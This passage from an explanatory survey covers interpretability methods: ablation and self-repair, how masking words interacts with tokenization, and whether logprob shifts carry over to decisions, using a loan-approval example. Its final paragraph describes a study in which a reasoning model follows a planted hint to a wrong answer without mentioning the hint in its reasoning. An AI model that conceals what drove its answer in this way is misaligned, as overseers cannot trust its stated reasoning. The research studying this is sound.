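Mueller ran the method again, using that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's preference between two next tokens. This revealed chains of earlier features that lead to it. In one chain, features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing sequences. Another chain starts with features that respond to all commas and narrows to commas in lists of numbers. The results also suggested a more precise label for the layer 3 feature, which mainly responds to numerical sequences rather than ordered lists in general.

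This example covers one feature in a tiny model, and the labels rest on Mueller's own reading of what activates each feature. It shows that a circuit can leave out important steps, but not how often that happens. Adding every local influence would bring in unimportant steps and make the circuit too large to understand. The new circuit already included features for citations, which may only reflect the many citations in the data.

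The other reason is redundancy, which can occur between components as well as between words. Two neurons might each drive a third close to its maximum, so that removing either one has little effect. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model, where the contributions of components usually add up and each one has a measurable effect. Components that take over when another fails were better documented. He recommends looking for redundant components by testing sets of them together, and by activating a component where it is normally inactive to see whether the behaviour appears.

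### Whether models repair themselves

McGrath and colleagues found apparent backups in a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, the answer's logit often fell by less than the layer had been contributing. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLP layers (the blocks that process each position separately), which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. For the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70 percent of the loss. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant because removing it has little effect.

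Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the removed component's direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the 0.3 difference is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models running on ordinary training text, but its size varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes more than made up for the loss. They estimate that perhaps 30 percent of it comes from normalisation. Models rescale their internal vectors before calculating logits, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others.

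*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes whether models repair the damage when a component is removed. It argues that some components, which it calls counterweights, always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. Suppose a neuron adds 5.0 to the logit of "true" and a counterweight subtracts 2.0. Removing the neuron also ends the counterweight's opposition, so the logit falls by only 3.0. The model appears to have repaired 2.0 of the damage, although no backup component became active.

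Ahmad and colleagues tested this by weakening and reversing the signal in steps while four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal had fallen far enough, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change linearly with the signal. Of 81 internal directions, 68 had a reliable slope; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). The researchers attribute at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But they studied only one task and chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

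Other findings point to opposition in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report that in five of seven families of open models, layers partly cancel what the previous layer has just added, even when nothing has been removed. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) argues that measuring components one by one in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method first removes the main components, then looks for others whose removal has become more harmful. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten attention heads from Pythia-410M one at a time weakened existing suppression and increased the response of backup heads. Models may well have both components that counteract others and components that serve as backups.

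When a word is masked, every later layer processes the edited prompt, so the logprob shift already includes all these responses. The shift is the correct total effect, but it doesn't show how much any one route contributed.

### Choosing a replacement inside the model

Researchers who remove a component have to choose what replaces its output, just as a tester masking a word has to choose what replaces the word. They can set the output to zero (zero ablation), to its average over many prompts (mean ablation), to its value on another prompt chosen at random (resample ablation), or to its value on a counterfactual prompt, which resembles the original but lacks the relevant information.

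Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement can make the model do worse. Deletion removes the information the component carried. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or enters a state it never encountered in training. This is essentially the earlier distinction between losing a word's content and damaging the prompt.

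For example, suppose a neuron has a value of 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, 3 would be neutral. Setting the neuron to 0 moves it further from 4 than the value for false statements, so it may act as an exaggerated signal for "false". Averages can mislead too. Mueller mentions a case, credited to Nanda, in which the joint values of two neurons lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, a combination that the neurons never produce.

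Li and Janson's solution, optimal ablation, is to search for the constant that disrupts the model least:

optimal constant = the value *a* that minimises the average difference between the model's predictions with the component fixed at *a* and its original predictions

The optimal constant is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about any particular one. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove the same information, so any harm they do beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing.

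The researchers tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0 percent of the loss under mean ablation. So for a typical component, almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation came from choosing zero as the replacement value. GPT-2-small is a very old model and this is one simple task, but the gap is large enough to make any figure from zero ablation suspect.

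Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because even the best constant may convey something false. It also measures only how well the model could do without information from the component.

### When the total effect is enough

An auditor can find out whether a name changes loan decisions without knowing the mechanism, by swapping names in otherwise identical applications and counting how many decisions change. If the bank rejects Ottoline and approves Peregrine on the same evidence, Ottoline has lost the loan whichever internal process was responsible. Evidence about components could even mislead the auditor, because a model might have one component that lowers approval for women and another that fully cancels it, so that no applicant is affected.

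Predicting the model's behaviour on new prompts usually requires knowing more than that a word affected the output. A tester who has deleted "Ottoline" can't predict how the model will treat "Mary", because that depends on whether it responds to gender or rarity. Mueller makes a similar distinction for components. Knowing which ones affect the output may be enough to edit a model or make it smaller, but understanding how it will generalise requires knowing at least some of the links behind their effects.

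Still, people can use a large set of varied tests to predict a model's behaviour well without knowing the mechanism, provided the new prompts resemble the ones tested. A mechanism that researchers identify on a narrow set of prompts may also not operate on others, so Mueller recommends checking it on data that differ in controlled ways. A bank that keeps the same application form can reasonably rely on average shifts from past applications. If it starts accepting free-form letters, those averages may no longer apply, and knowing what the model had responded to would help the bank work out which of them still do.

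## Whether masking a word removes exactly one word

Masking a word works as an experiment only if the tester changes nothing else. But models process tokens, which don't always match words. Deleting a word can change how the tokenizer splits the next one, and it moves every later token to a new position. Other masking methods avoid these side effects but may not remove the word completely. To attribute a logprob shift to the word, the tester therefore needs to know what else the edit changed.

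### One sentence through a tokenizer

Many explanations of tokenization still use OpenAI's GPT-2. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives the vocabulary of its tokenizer as 50,257 tokens. The tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this algorithm starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

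The tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the word. On his weblog, Willison shows that "The" at the start of a sentence is token 464 and " the" in the middle is token 262. Some words also split differently depending on whether a space comes before them. In *bart tokenizer tokenises same word differently*, the Stack Overflow user andrea noticed that BART, an older model that splits words by the same rules as GPT-2, treats "Thames" as one token after a space but as two, "Th" and "ames", at the start of a text. Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces*, consider such inconsistencies a fault and suspect that they make complex words harder for models to handle.

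The table shows what these rules do to "The Thames is a river". An underscore stands for a space.

| Edit | Tokens |
|---|---|
| None | The / _Thames / _is / _a / _river |
| Delete "Thames" and one space | The / _is / _a / _river |
| Delete "Thames" but keep both spaces | The / _ / _is / _a / _river |
| Delete "The" from the text | Th / ames / _is / _a / _river |
| Delete "The" from the list of tokens | _Thames / _is / _a / _river |
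| Replace "Thames" with "London" | The / _London / _is / _a / _river |
| Type "[MASK]" instead of "Thames" | The / _[ / MASK / ] / _is / _a / _river |
| Block attention to "Thames", or zero its cache | The / _Thames / _is / _a / _river |

Deleting a word from the middle of a text doesn't change its neighbours' tokens, because tokens in this kind of vocabulary don't span the spaces between words. Deleting the first word can change the next word's tokens. If the tester edits the text and runs the tokenizer again, "Thames" loses its leading space and splits into two tokens. If the tester removes "The" from the list of tokens instead, "Thames" stays whole, but the text now begins with a space. The two procedures give the model different prompts, although a tester would describe both as deleting "The". Jiang and colleagues remove a word's tokens and keep all the others unchanged.

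A stray space may also affect the result. Cook, in *Practical consequences of tokenization details*, relays a report that some open models played chess much worse when the prompt ended in "2. " rather than "2.", because the models had learned moves as tokens that include the space. A tester who deletes the last word of a prompt but leaves the space before it could cause the same problem. The report is second-hand and gives no figures, but deleting the space too is easy.

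Typing "[MASK]" doesn't work as a placeholder in an ordinary generative model. GPT-2 has no mask token, which is why DeBERTa's *gpt2 tokenizer* adds one to the vocabulary. Without it, GPT-2 receives an opening bracket, some capital letters (possibly in several pieces) and a closing bracket, and may treat them as a redaction or a blank to fill in. The same can happen with any unregistered marker. In *BartTokenizer with vocab.json and merge.txt which were created by ByteLevelBPETokenizer*, a forum user describes a start-of-text marker that was split into three ordinary tokens. Registering the marker keeps it as one token, but the model still hasn't been trained on text with gaps, a problem Madsen and colleagues point out.

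### Masking part of a word

Some tools score each token separately, which can mislead when a word has several tokens. *GPT2Tokenizer.decode maps unicode sequences to the same string '�'* lists the GPT-2 tokens of "I can't do this anymore" as "I", " can", "'t", " do", " this" and " anymore". Deleting "'t" reverses the meaning by leaving "I can do this anymore", while deleting " can" leaves "I't do this anymore". Neither edit tests what the model would do without "can't", and adding the two shifts wouldn't help, because the pieces of a word only have their usual meaning together.

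Masking one token is a particular problem for numbers, because the remaining tokens can form a different number. Zheng and colleagues mention that Llama-3.1's tokenizer splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". If a loan application asks for that amount, deleting the last token reduces it to 100000. The model might well become more willing to approve the loan, but the shift would measure the effect of asking for a tenth of the money.

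Replacing one piece of a word has a similar problem. In the earlier example, where "spending" is split into "_sp" and "ending", replacing "_sp" with "_b" gives "bending". The marginalisation method of Shilpika and colleagues lets one token take any value in the vocabulary without shortening the prompt. For "Passage", it compared "age" with other endings to "Pass", such as "entence", which gave "Passentence". The result applies to "age" in that position, not to the whole word "Passage".

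Leap Laboratories' *Why did ChatGPT say that?* introduced PIZZA, an open-source tool from 2024 that scores the influence of each part of a prompt, even for closed models. In its main example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled 'pencils', John enters the room, and GPT-3.5 has to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. John can see only the label, so "pencils" is the most important word for a correct answer. PIZZA scores "pen", "cil" and "s" separately, at 0.09 each, compared with 0.36 for "apple". Deleting "cil" would change the label to "pens", and deleting "s" would change it to "pencil". John would still expect something to write with, so a low score for either piece wouldn't show that the label had little influence.

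The three scores may not come from separate deletions. Every token from "box" to the closing quotation mark after "pencils" has the same score of 0.09. PIZZA can mask large overlapping chunks of a prompt first, then divide only the chunks that had a large effect. Leap Laboratories doesn't say whether it used that option. If it did, the three scores are a single measurement of a longer passage. That would avoid the problem of partial words, but readers of the list would wrongly assume that the tool had tested "cil" by itself.

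Leap Laboratories used GPT-2's tokenizer because they didn't have access to the tokenizers of closed models, and they acknowledge that this may hide important details. GPT-3.5 still splits the edited text with its own tokenizer, so the substitution affects only where PIZZA cuts the text. It does little harm if PIZZA masks whole words, since the spaces are in the same places for every tokenizer. Leap Laboratories could also have used ChatGPT's own tokenizer, which OpenAI had published and whose token numbers for "hello world" Cook quotes.

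### How models assemble words from pieces

Models have to put split words back together, a process called detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that models combine the meaning of a split word at its last token in the early to middle layers. In its experiments, the last token of a split word attended more to the tokens just before it in layers 1 and 2 than a single-token word did, and less in later layers. The researchers could not recover 23 percent of split words from their last tokens, so models may not assemble every word this way.

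Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, artificially split words that normally have one token. They compared the model's internal vector at the last piece with its vector for the intact word, both taken near the end of the network. In Llama-2-7B, the fifth of splits with the most similar vectors gave the same most likely next token as the intact word in 78 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the least similar fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" worked well. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it read the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

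To find where a model combines the pieces of a split word, Busigin and Pinter copied activations between splits that shared a piece, such as "po" plus "or" and "err" plus "or". Copying the attention output of layer 1 at the last piece closed 53 percent of the gap between a failed split and a successful one, a large effect for one component. Attention carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the next MLP block combines it with the last piece. In longer words, the middle pieces help pass the signal along. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested, but the process took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding and 5 to 10 in those with learned positions.

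This suggests that once the model has processed the prompt, the last piece of a word may contain most of its meaning. Masking an earlier piece at that point might then have little effect, even if the word matters a lot. However, Busigin and Pinter studied only words with a normal single-token form, so they did not test words that the tokenizer always splits, which include many rare words, technical terms and names.

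### Unusual splits of the same text

Masking can also leave a word in pieces that the tokenizer would not have chosen. Removing "cil" from the list of tokens leaves "pen" and "s", although the tokenizer might use one token for "pens". Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of such splits by dividing whole prompts into tokens at random without changing the text. Among models trained to follow instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B retained 93.4 percent of its usual performance on 20 English benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7 percent and OLMo-2-7B 73.1 percent. Models without that training seemed to treat the odd splits as misspellings and imitated them, producing text such as "I aam glade tio hear".

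More recent results show that English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. Random splits reduced performance by an average of 23.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Performance fell more in languages whose words normally have more tokens.

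Both studies split all or nearly all of the prompt, so one badly split word should do much less harm. But they measured benchmark performance, which may not change when a logprob moves by 0.1 or 0.2 nats. Their results also conflict on which tasks are most sensitive. Zheng and colleagues found larger losses on multiple-choice questions than on questions with short written answers, while Ghosh and Jyothi found the opposite. So it is hard to predict how much an unusual split would affect a masking test that scores a single answer token.

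Splitting a number into different tokens can improve a model's answers. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B got 36.5 percent of sums with ten-digit numbers right under its usual tokenization, and 70.2 percent when they grouped the digits in threes from the right. So if masking changes how a number splits, it can change the answer without removing any digits.

### What happens to the later tokens

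Deleting a word moves every later token forward by the number of tokens in that word. In a model with learned positions, such as GPT-2, each of those later tokens then gets a different position vector. Most newer models use rotary encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between tokens. In these models, deleting "steady" from the loan sentence brings "income" one place closer to "Applicant" but leaves the distance between "income" and "payment" unchanged. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) points out that positions also matter for assembling words split into several tokens.

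A replacement keeps later tokens in place only if it has the same number of tokens as the original. The typed "[MASK]" in the table has at least three tokens, so it pushes "is a river" back by at least two places.

Blocking attention to a word is more reliable than deleting it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses blocking to avoid changing token positions and retokenizing the text. If the tester blocks attention to "steady" in every layer from the start, no later token can get information from it, although a gap remains in the position numbering.

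Comparing deletion with attention blocking also measures the effect of position. In a model where only attention carries information between positions, fully blocking attention to a word has the same effect as deleting its tokens and leaving the position numbers of later tokens unchanged. Any difference between the deletion shift and the blocking shift must therefore come from the change in positions. If deleting "steady" gives a shift of 0.29 nats and blocking it gives 0.26, the change in positions accounts for 0.03 nats.

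### What a zeroed cache leaves behind

Timing matters with both blocking and cache zeroing. While the model processes the prompt, it can store the information that the income is steady in the vectors for "income". If the tester blocks or zeroes "steady" only after this, that copy remains, and the model can still use it to write the answer. A small shift may then mean that the vectors for later tokens already contained the information the model needed from the word. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their cache zeroing.

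They also note that zeroing a word does not block attention to it. For each position, the cache holds a key, which determines how much attention the position receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Setting the key to zero makes the position's attention score zero, but a position with a score of zero still receives some attention.

Suppose an attention head gives "steady", "income" and "and" scores of 1, 1 and 0, and ignores every other position. After the softmax, their weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. Blocking "steady" leaves 0.73 for "income" and 0.27 for "and". Zeroing "steady" changes its score to 0, so the three weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The 0.21 for "steady" contributes nothing because its value is also zero. The head's output is the same mixture of "income" and "and" as with blocking, but about a fifth weaker.

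Zeroing can disturb a head that gave the word almost no attention. If the score for "steady" had been −3, its weight would have been about 0.01, and zeroing would raise it to 0.21. The head's output would become weaker even though "steady" had contributed little to it. This is an example of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. The effect should usually be smaller in a long prompt, where many more positions share the attention.

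### How far the masking methods agree

Jiang and colleagues ranked words by deleting them, but suppressed the chosen word by cache zeroing so that the model would still answer the original question with its token positions unchanged. To check whether using two different methods mattered, they repeated the ranking on GSM8K with cache zeroing.

| Model | Same word chosen | Accuracy, ranked by deletion | Accuracy, ranked by zeroing |
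|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 90.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

This is reassuring for their procedure but weaker evidence that the two methods measure the same thing. The procedure chose the highest-ranked word that the model, acting as judge, judged inert, which was not necessarily the word with the largest shift. Because the judge's instructions discouraged it from calling numbers inert, the two rankings could place the numbers in completely different positions and still lead to the same choice.

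The figure for Gemma-3-12B is particularly hard to interpret because the judge found an inert word on only 15.9 percent of GSM8K questions in the main experiments. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they counted questions where neither ranking produced a word. If they counted them as agreement, the 8 percent of questions where the rankings disagreed could be half of those that had a word to choose. For Qwen-3.5-4B, which had an inert word on 92.1 percent of questions, the same calculation still gives agreement of nearly 90 percent.

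The small changes in accuracy add little evidence. Qwen's two rankings led to different choices on 9.7 percent of questions, and suppressing a word changed its final answer less than a quarter of the time in the main experiment. Even if the two methods had nothing in common on the questions where the choices differed, accuracy would probably have changed by no more than a couple of points.

*SyntaxShap* (2024) compares two other edits, blocking attention to unimportant tokens and replacing them with random ones. For Mistral 7B, the choice made little difference to how faithful the explanations appeared. For GPT-2, random tokens made them look slightly less faithful, but the ranking of explanation methods stayed the same. Neither comparison shows whether a word's shift would be similar in size under both edits. The results are somewhat reassuring for a tester who wants to pick out an influential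 word, but one who reports a shift of 0.29 nats should still name the masking method.

### What better design can fix

Careful design can prevent most errors at word boundaries. Testers can use the model's own tokenizer, print the tokens before and after each edit, and mask all of a word's pieces together. Miglani and colleagues explain that Captum supports this kind of masking by letting users group tokens into one feature and choose its replacement. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses words rather than tokens so that it can compare models, since Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens and Qwen3-8B doesn't. Starting every prompt with a fixed label such as "Application:" keeps the tested words from losing their leading spaces.

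Grouping tokens into words still requires a decision about what counts as a word. Jiang and colleagues divide text at spaces and punctuation, which could separate "can" from "'t", depending on how they treat apostrophes. Dividing only at spaces would keep "can't" together but separate "New" from "York". It also wouldn't work for Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words.

The position problem has no complete solution, because removing a word either moves the later words up or leaves a gap in the positions. With an open model, the tester can at least measure the difference by comparing the results of deleting the word and of blocking attention to it. A tester with a closed model can only edit the text, so the best option is to replace the word with text that has the same number of tokens. This measures the effect of substituting the word rather than removing it.

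Words that always split into several tokens are a problem even for substitution. "Mary" is a single token in PIZZA's list, while a rare name such as "Ottoline" probably has several. Swapping one for the other in a loan application changes the number of tokens and the processing needed to assemble the name, as well as anything the name suggests about the applicant. The tester could use only names with equal numbers of tokens, but that would exclude many of the rare names an auditor might most want to check.

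## Whether a logprob shift carries over to the decision

Even if a tester removes one word and changes nothing else, the test measures only a logprob shift in nats, while the bank wants to know whether the model would have denied the loan without that word. The size of the shift doesn't settle this, because a small shift can reverse the decision and a large one can leave it unchanged.

### The same change on different scales

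The table shows four changes in P(approve) for a model that can only answer "approve" or "deny".

| P(approve), full → masked | Logprob shift | Log-odds shift | Does the likelier answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 → 0.99 | 0.009 | 2.31 | No |
| 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.98 | No |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 | No |

In the first row, denials become ten times as common, yet the logprob of "approve" hardly changes. The third row has the smallest log-odds shift but is the only one in which the decision changes.

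The first row is an example of saturation. A logprob can't rise above zero, so the logprob of a nearly certain answer is close to zero and stays there unless the model becomes much less certain. With two possible answers, a small logprob shift is roughly (1 − p) times the log-odds shift, where p is the probability of the answer. When p is 0.999, a small change in log-odds changes the logprob by only about a thousandth as much. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of conflicting instructions in Llama-2, gives a more extreme example. A rise from 99 to 99.9999 percent changes the logprob by only 0.01 nats but raises the log-odds by 9.2.

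The paper prefers log-odds because they change by the same amount wherever the model starts. If an edit multiplies the weight of "approve" by *a* and the weight of "deny" by *b*, then:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(a / b)

Log-odds are therefore better for comparing how strongly two words influence the model, especially if the model is more confident on one prompt than on the other. An auditor might also care how many applicants would get a different answer, and probabilities are better for estimating that.

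The choice of scale has changed experimental results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) copied activations between runs of GPT-2 XL to find where it stores facts. It used a ratio to measure how far the last token of the subject stood out. The ratio was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using the logit difference between two answers. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that a modest increase in the logit difference can look like a sudden jump in probability.

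### Comparing the answer with a rival

A contrastive score measures the change in log-odds between two named answers. Yin and Neubig illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Many properties of the prompt favour "barking", including the grammar, which calls for a word ending in "-ing". The word "dog" stood out when they compared "barking" with "crying", and "stop" stood out when they compared it with "walking". Each comparison helps explain why the model preferred "barking" to one particular alternative, which is a narrower question than why it chose "barking" at all.

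They also checked whether contrastive scores are better at finding the word that settles a point of grammar, such as "teenagers" in a sentence that needs "themselves" and not "herself". They averaged 1 divided by the rank of that word, so a method that always ranked it first would score 1. Erasing one word at a time scored 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.64 for GPT-Neo, and the contrastive version scored 0.65 and 0.71. Random scores gave 0.58 and 0.59. The gains are modest, and the models are very old. For GPT-2, the gain came from sentences on which the model chose the grammatical word. When it chose wrongly, both versions scored 0.55.

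Contrastive scores ignore any change that affects both answers equally. Suppose the loan model can also ask for more documents:

| Answer | Full prompt | One word masked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Deny | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Ask for documents | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The logprob of "approve" falls by 0.22 nats, but the log-odds of "approve" against "deny" remain 0.51. Masking the word made the model less likely to give either answer but didn't change the odds between them. A tester who reports only the log-odds would miss the extra requests for documents. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) makes a related case for looking at probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because they show whether another token now ranks above both answers.

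*How to use and interpret activation patching* mentions another ambiguity. The logprob difference between two answers can grow because the chosen answer's logprob rose or because the other answer's fell. Reporting both logprobs resolves this and requires no extra computation.

### How close the rival was

A logprob shift from masking a word reverses the decision if it makes the margin negative. The margin is the logprob of the originally chosen answer minus that of its nearest rival.

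For the original loan sentence, the probability is 0.80 for "approve" and 0.20 for "deny", a log-odds margin of 1.39. Deleting "steady" reduces the log-odds by 0.98 and deleting "income" reduces them by 0.72, so neither deletion alone changes the decision. If the two effects added up, deleting both words would reduce the log-odds by 1.70, and P(approve) would fall to 0.42, making "deny" more likely.

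Jiang and colleagues' example of deleting "and" began with a much smaller margin. "Complete" was at 14.4 percent and "significant" at 12.1, a difference of 0.17 nats, so a shift of 0.53 nats was enough to put "significant" ahead. All other words had a combined probability of 73.5 percent, so the model had no strong preference for either. When two candidates are this close, even numerical noise can change which one is ahead. The shift is real, but the change of word reflects how close the candidates were as much as the effect of deleting "and".

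The flip also concerned one word partway through the model's reasoning, and an argument can reach the same conclusion with either "complete" or "significant". When Jiang and colleagues suppressed a prompt word, most final answers on GSM8K stayed the same, and more than half of the first differences between the old and new responses were in something other than numbers, logic or named entities. A pivot word may therefore determine only the next word.

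The effect of a shift also depends on how the bank uses the model's output. If the software always takes the likelier answer, a fall in P(approve) from 0.80 to 0.60 doesn't change the decision. If it samples an answer from the probabilities, denials rise by about 20 in every 100 runs. If the bank approves only applications that score above 0.75, the same fall turns an approval into a denial.

### Several wordings of one answer

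A model can express the same decision in several ways, and each wording takes some of the probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) called this problem "surface form competition" in their paper of the same name. If "computer" is the listed answer to a multiple-choice question, any probability the model gives to "PC" doesn't count towards that answer, so a wrong option may score higher.

Masking can move probability between wordings without changing the decision:

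| Answer | Full prompt | One word masked |
|---|---|---|
| "approve" | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| "accept" | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| "deny" | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The logprob of "approve" falls by 0.54 nats. A contrastive score doesn't help, because the log-odds of "approve" against "deny" fall by the same amount. Yet the model's probability of giving the loan is 0.70 both before and after masking.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the problem as follows:

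surface form competition = sum over listed answers of [P(all wordings of the answer) − P(listed wording)]

It also gives a condition under which the competition can't affect the model's choice: the total probability of all unlisted strings must be smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. The full prompt meets this condition, since "accept" has a probability of 0.15 and the gap is 0.25, but the masked prompt doesn't, since "accept" has 0.38 and the gap is 0.02. A tester should therefore check both prompts.

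Holtzman and colleagues correct for the problem by reweighting each option according to how likely it is in that kind of task without the specific question. This can improve answers to multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't change a logprob shift, because the same correction applies to the answer under the full and masked prompts and cancels in the subtraction.

Adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings before taking the logarithm does help. In a task where any two-digit year later than a given one is correct, *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the correct years and subtracts those of the incorrect ones. This is easy when answers are one token long, but nobody can list every equivalent wording of a whole sentence, so it is usually better to write a prompt that permits only a few fixed answers.

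### Shifts spread over a long answer

Teacher forcing makes the wording problem worse for long answers because the tester scores one exact text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the logprob of the original text drops sharply if masking merely leads the model to reword the same idea.

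Their results show how much this can matter. They had models write short biographies from lists of facts, then used several methods to select the facts behind a given sentence. To test a selection, they measured how well the sentence survived when the prompt contained only the selected facts, and subtracted how well it survived without them. A larger gap means a better selection. They measured survival both by teacher forcing and by generating a new biography and using another model to judge whether it still implied the sentence. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B:

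| How the facts were selected | Gap judged by meaning | Gap by teacher-forced logprob |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words in the sentence | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| The researchers' trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.147 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.180 |

Word matching looks far better than the other methods by logprob, but worse than the trained interpreter by meaning. It selects facts that contain the sentence's own words, and removing those facts makes the exact wording less likely. To judge meaning, Rezaee and colleagues ignored the judge's "neutral" verdict and compared only implication with contradiction. A new biography that left out a fact could therefore get a middling score, which would narrow the gap in meaning scores. The true difference between the two columns may be smaller, but the change in ranking is still a good reason not to treat a logprob shift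 over a long text as a change in what the text claims.

In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) looked at where in a text the logprobs change when one or a few words differ. They compared pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself" in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative logprob, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability.

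When nonsense sentences differed in a single real word, that word accounted for most of the difference, as it should. In the two grammar tasks, the changed words accounted for at most half. They accounted for more in ambiguous sentences, sometimes for the whole difference. In pairs about stereotypes, such as "the rich" against "the poor", the full stop at the end also contributed for every model. Prins and colleagues suggest that the full stop's contribution can show whether a model predicted that the sentence would continue.

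They interpret the spread as evidence that models rely on unexpected cues. That seems too strong, because a changed word can legitimately affect what should come next. But the finding is a useful warning for masking tests that add up the logprobs of an answer's tokens. For example, masking a word might lower the logprob of the answer "Approved." by 0.29 nats, with 0.05 coming from "Approved" and 0.24 from the full stop. The model may still approve but now be more likely to continue with ", subject to a guarantor". Printing the shift for each token, rather than only the total, would reveal this.

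### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the decision depends on what they write. If x is the prompt, r a piece of reasoning and d the decision, then:

P(d | x) = sum over r of P(r | x) × P(d | x, r)

Masking a word can change how likely the model is to write each piece of reasoning, how it decides after writing it, or both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the loan model can write only two pieces of reasoning. In r1 it argues that the income covers the repayments, and in r2 that the missed payment is a warning sign.

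| | P(r1) | P(approve) after r1 | P(approve) after r2 | P(approve) overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| One word masked | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

If the tester keeps r1 in place and scores only the verdict, P(approve) is 0.95 with or without the word, so the shift is zero. If the tester masks the word and lets the model reason again, P(approve) falls from 0.86 to 0.32, a shift of 0.99 nats, and the usual decision changes from approval to denial. The word affects the verdict only through the reasoning, which the tester held fixed in the first case.

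Jiang and colleagues score the whole response, so their score includes the change in P(r1), which falls by a factor of three, or 1.10 nats. But they average over tokens. If the response has 100 tokens, the average shift is 0.011 nats per token, well below the 0.1 they require to call a word influential, so their test would miss a word that reverses the decision.

The same score can also make masking appear to affect the decision when it does not. Suppose masking the word makes the model reword the argument in r1 60 percent of the time, while P(r2) stays at 0.1. P(r1) again falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but the reworded argument also leads to approval with probability 0.95, so P(approve) stays at 0.86.

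Nobody can sum over every possible piece of reasoning in a real model, but the tester can estimate the sum by having the model reason many times from each prompt. With access to logprobs, the tester can read P(approve) after each sample of reasoning and average the results, which usually gives a more precise estimate than counting final verdicts.

### What resampling has shown

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to study hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

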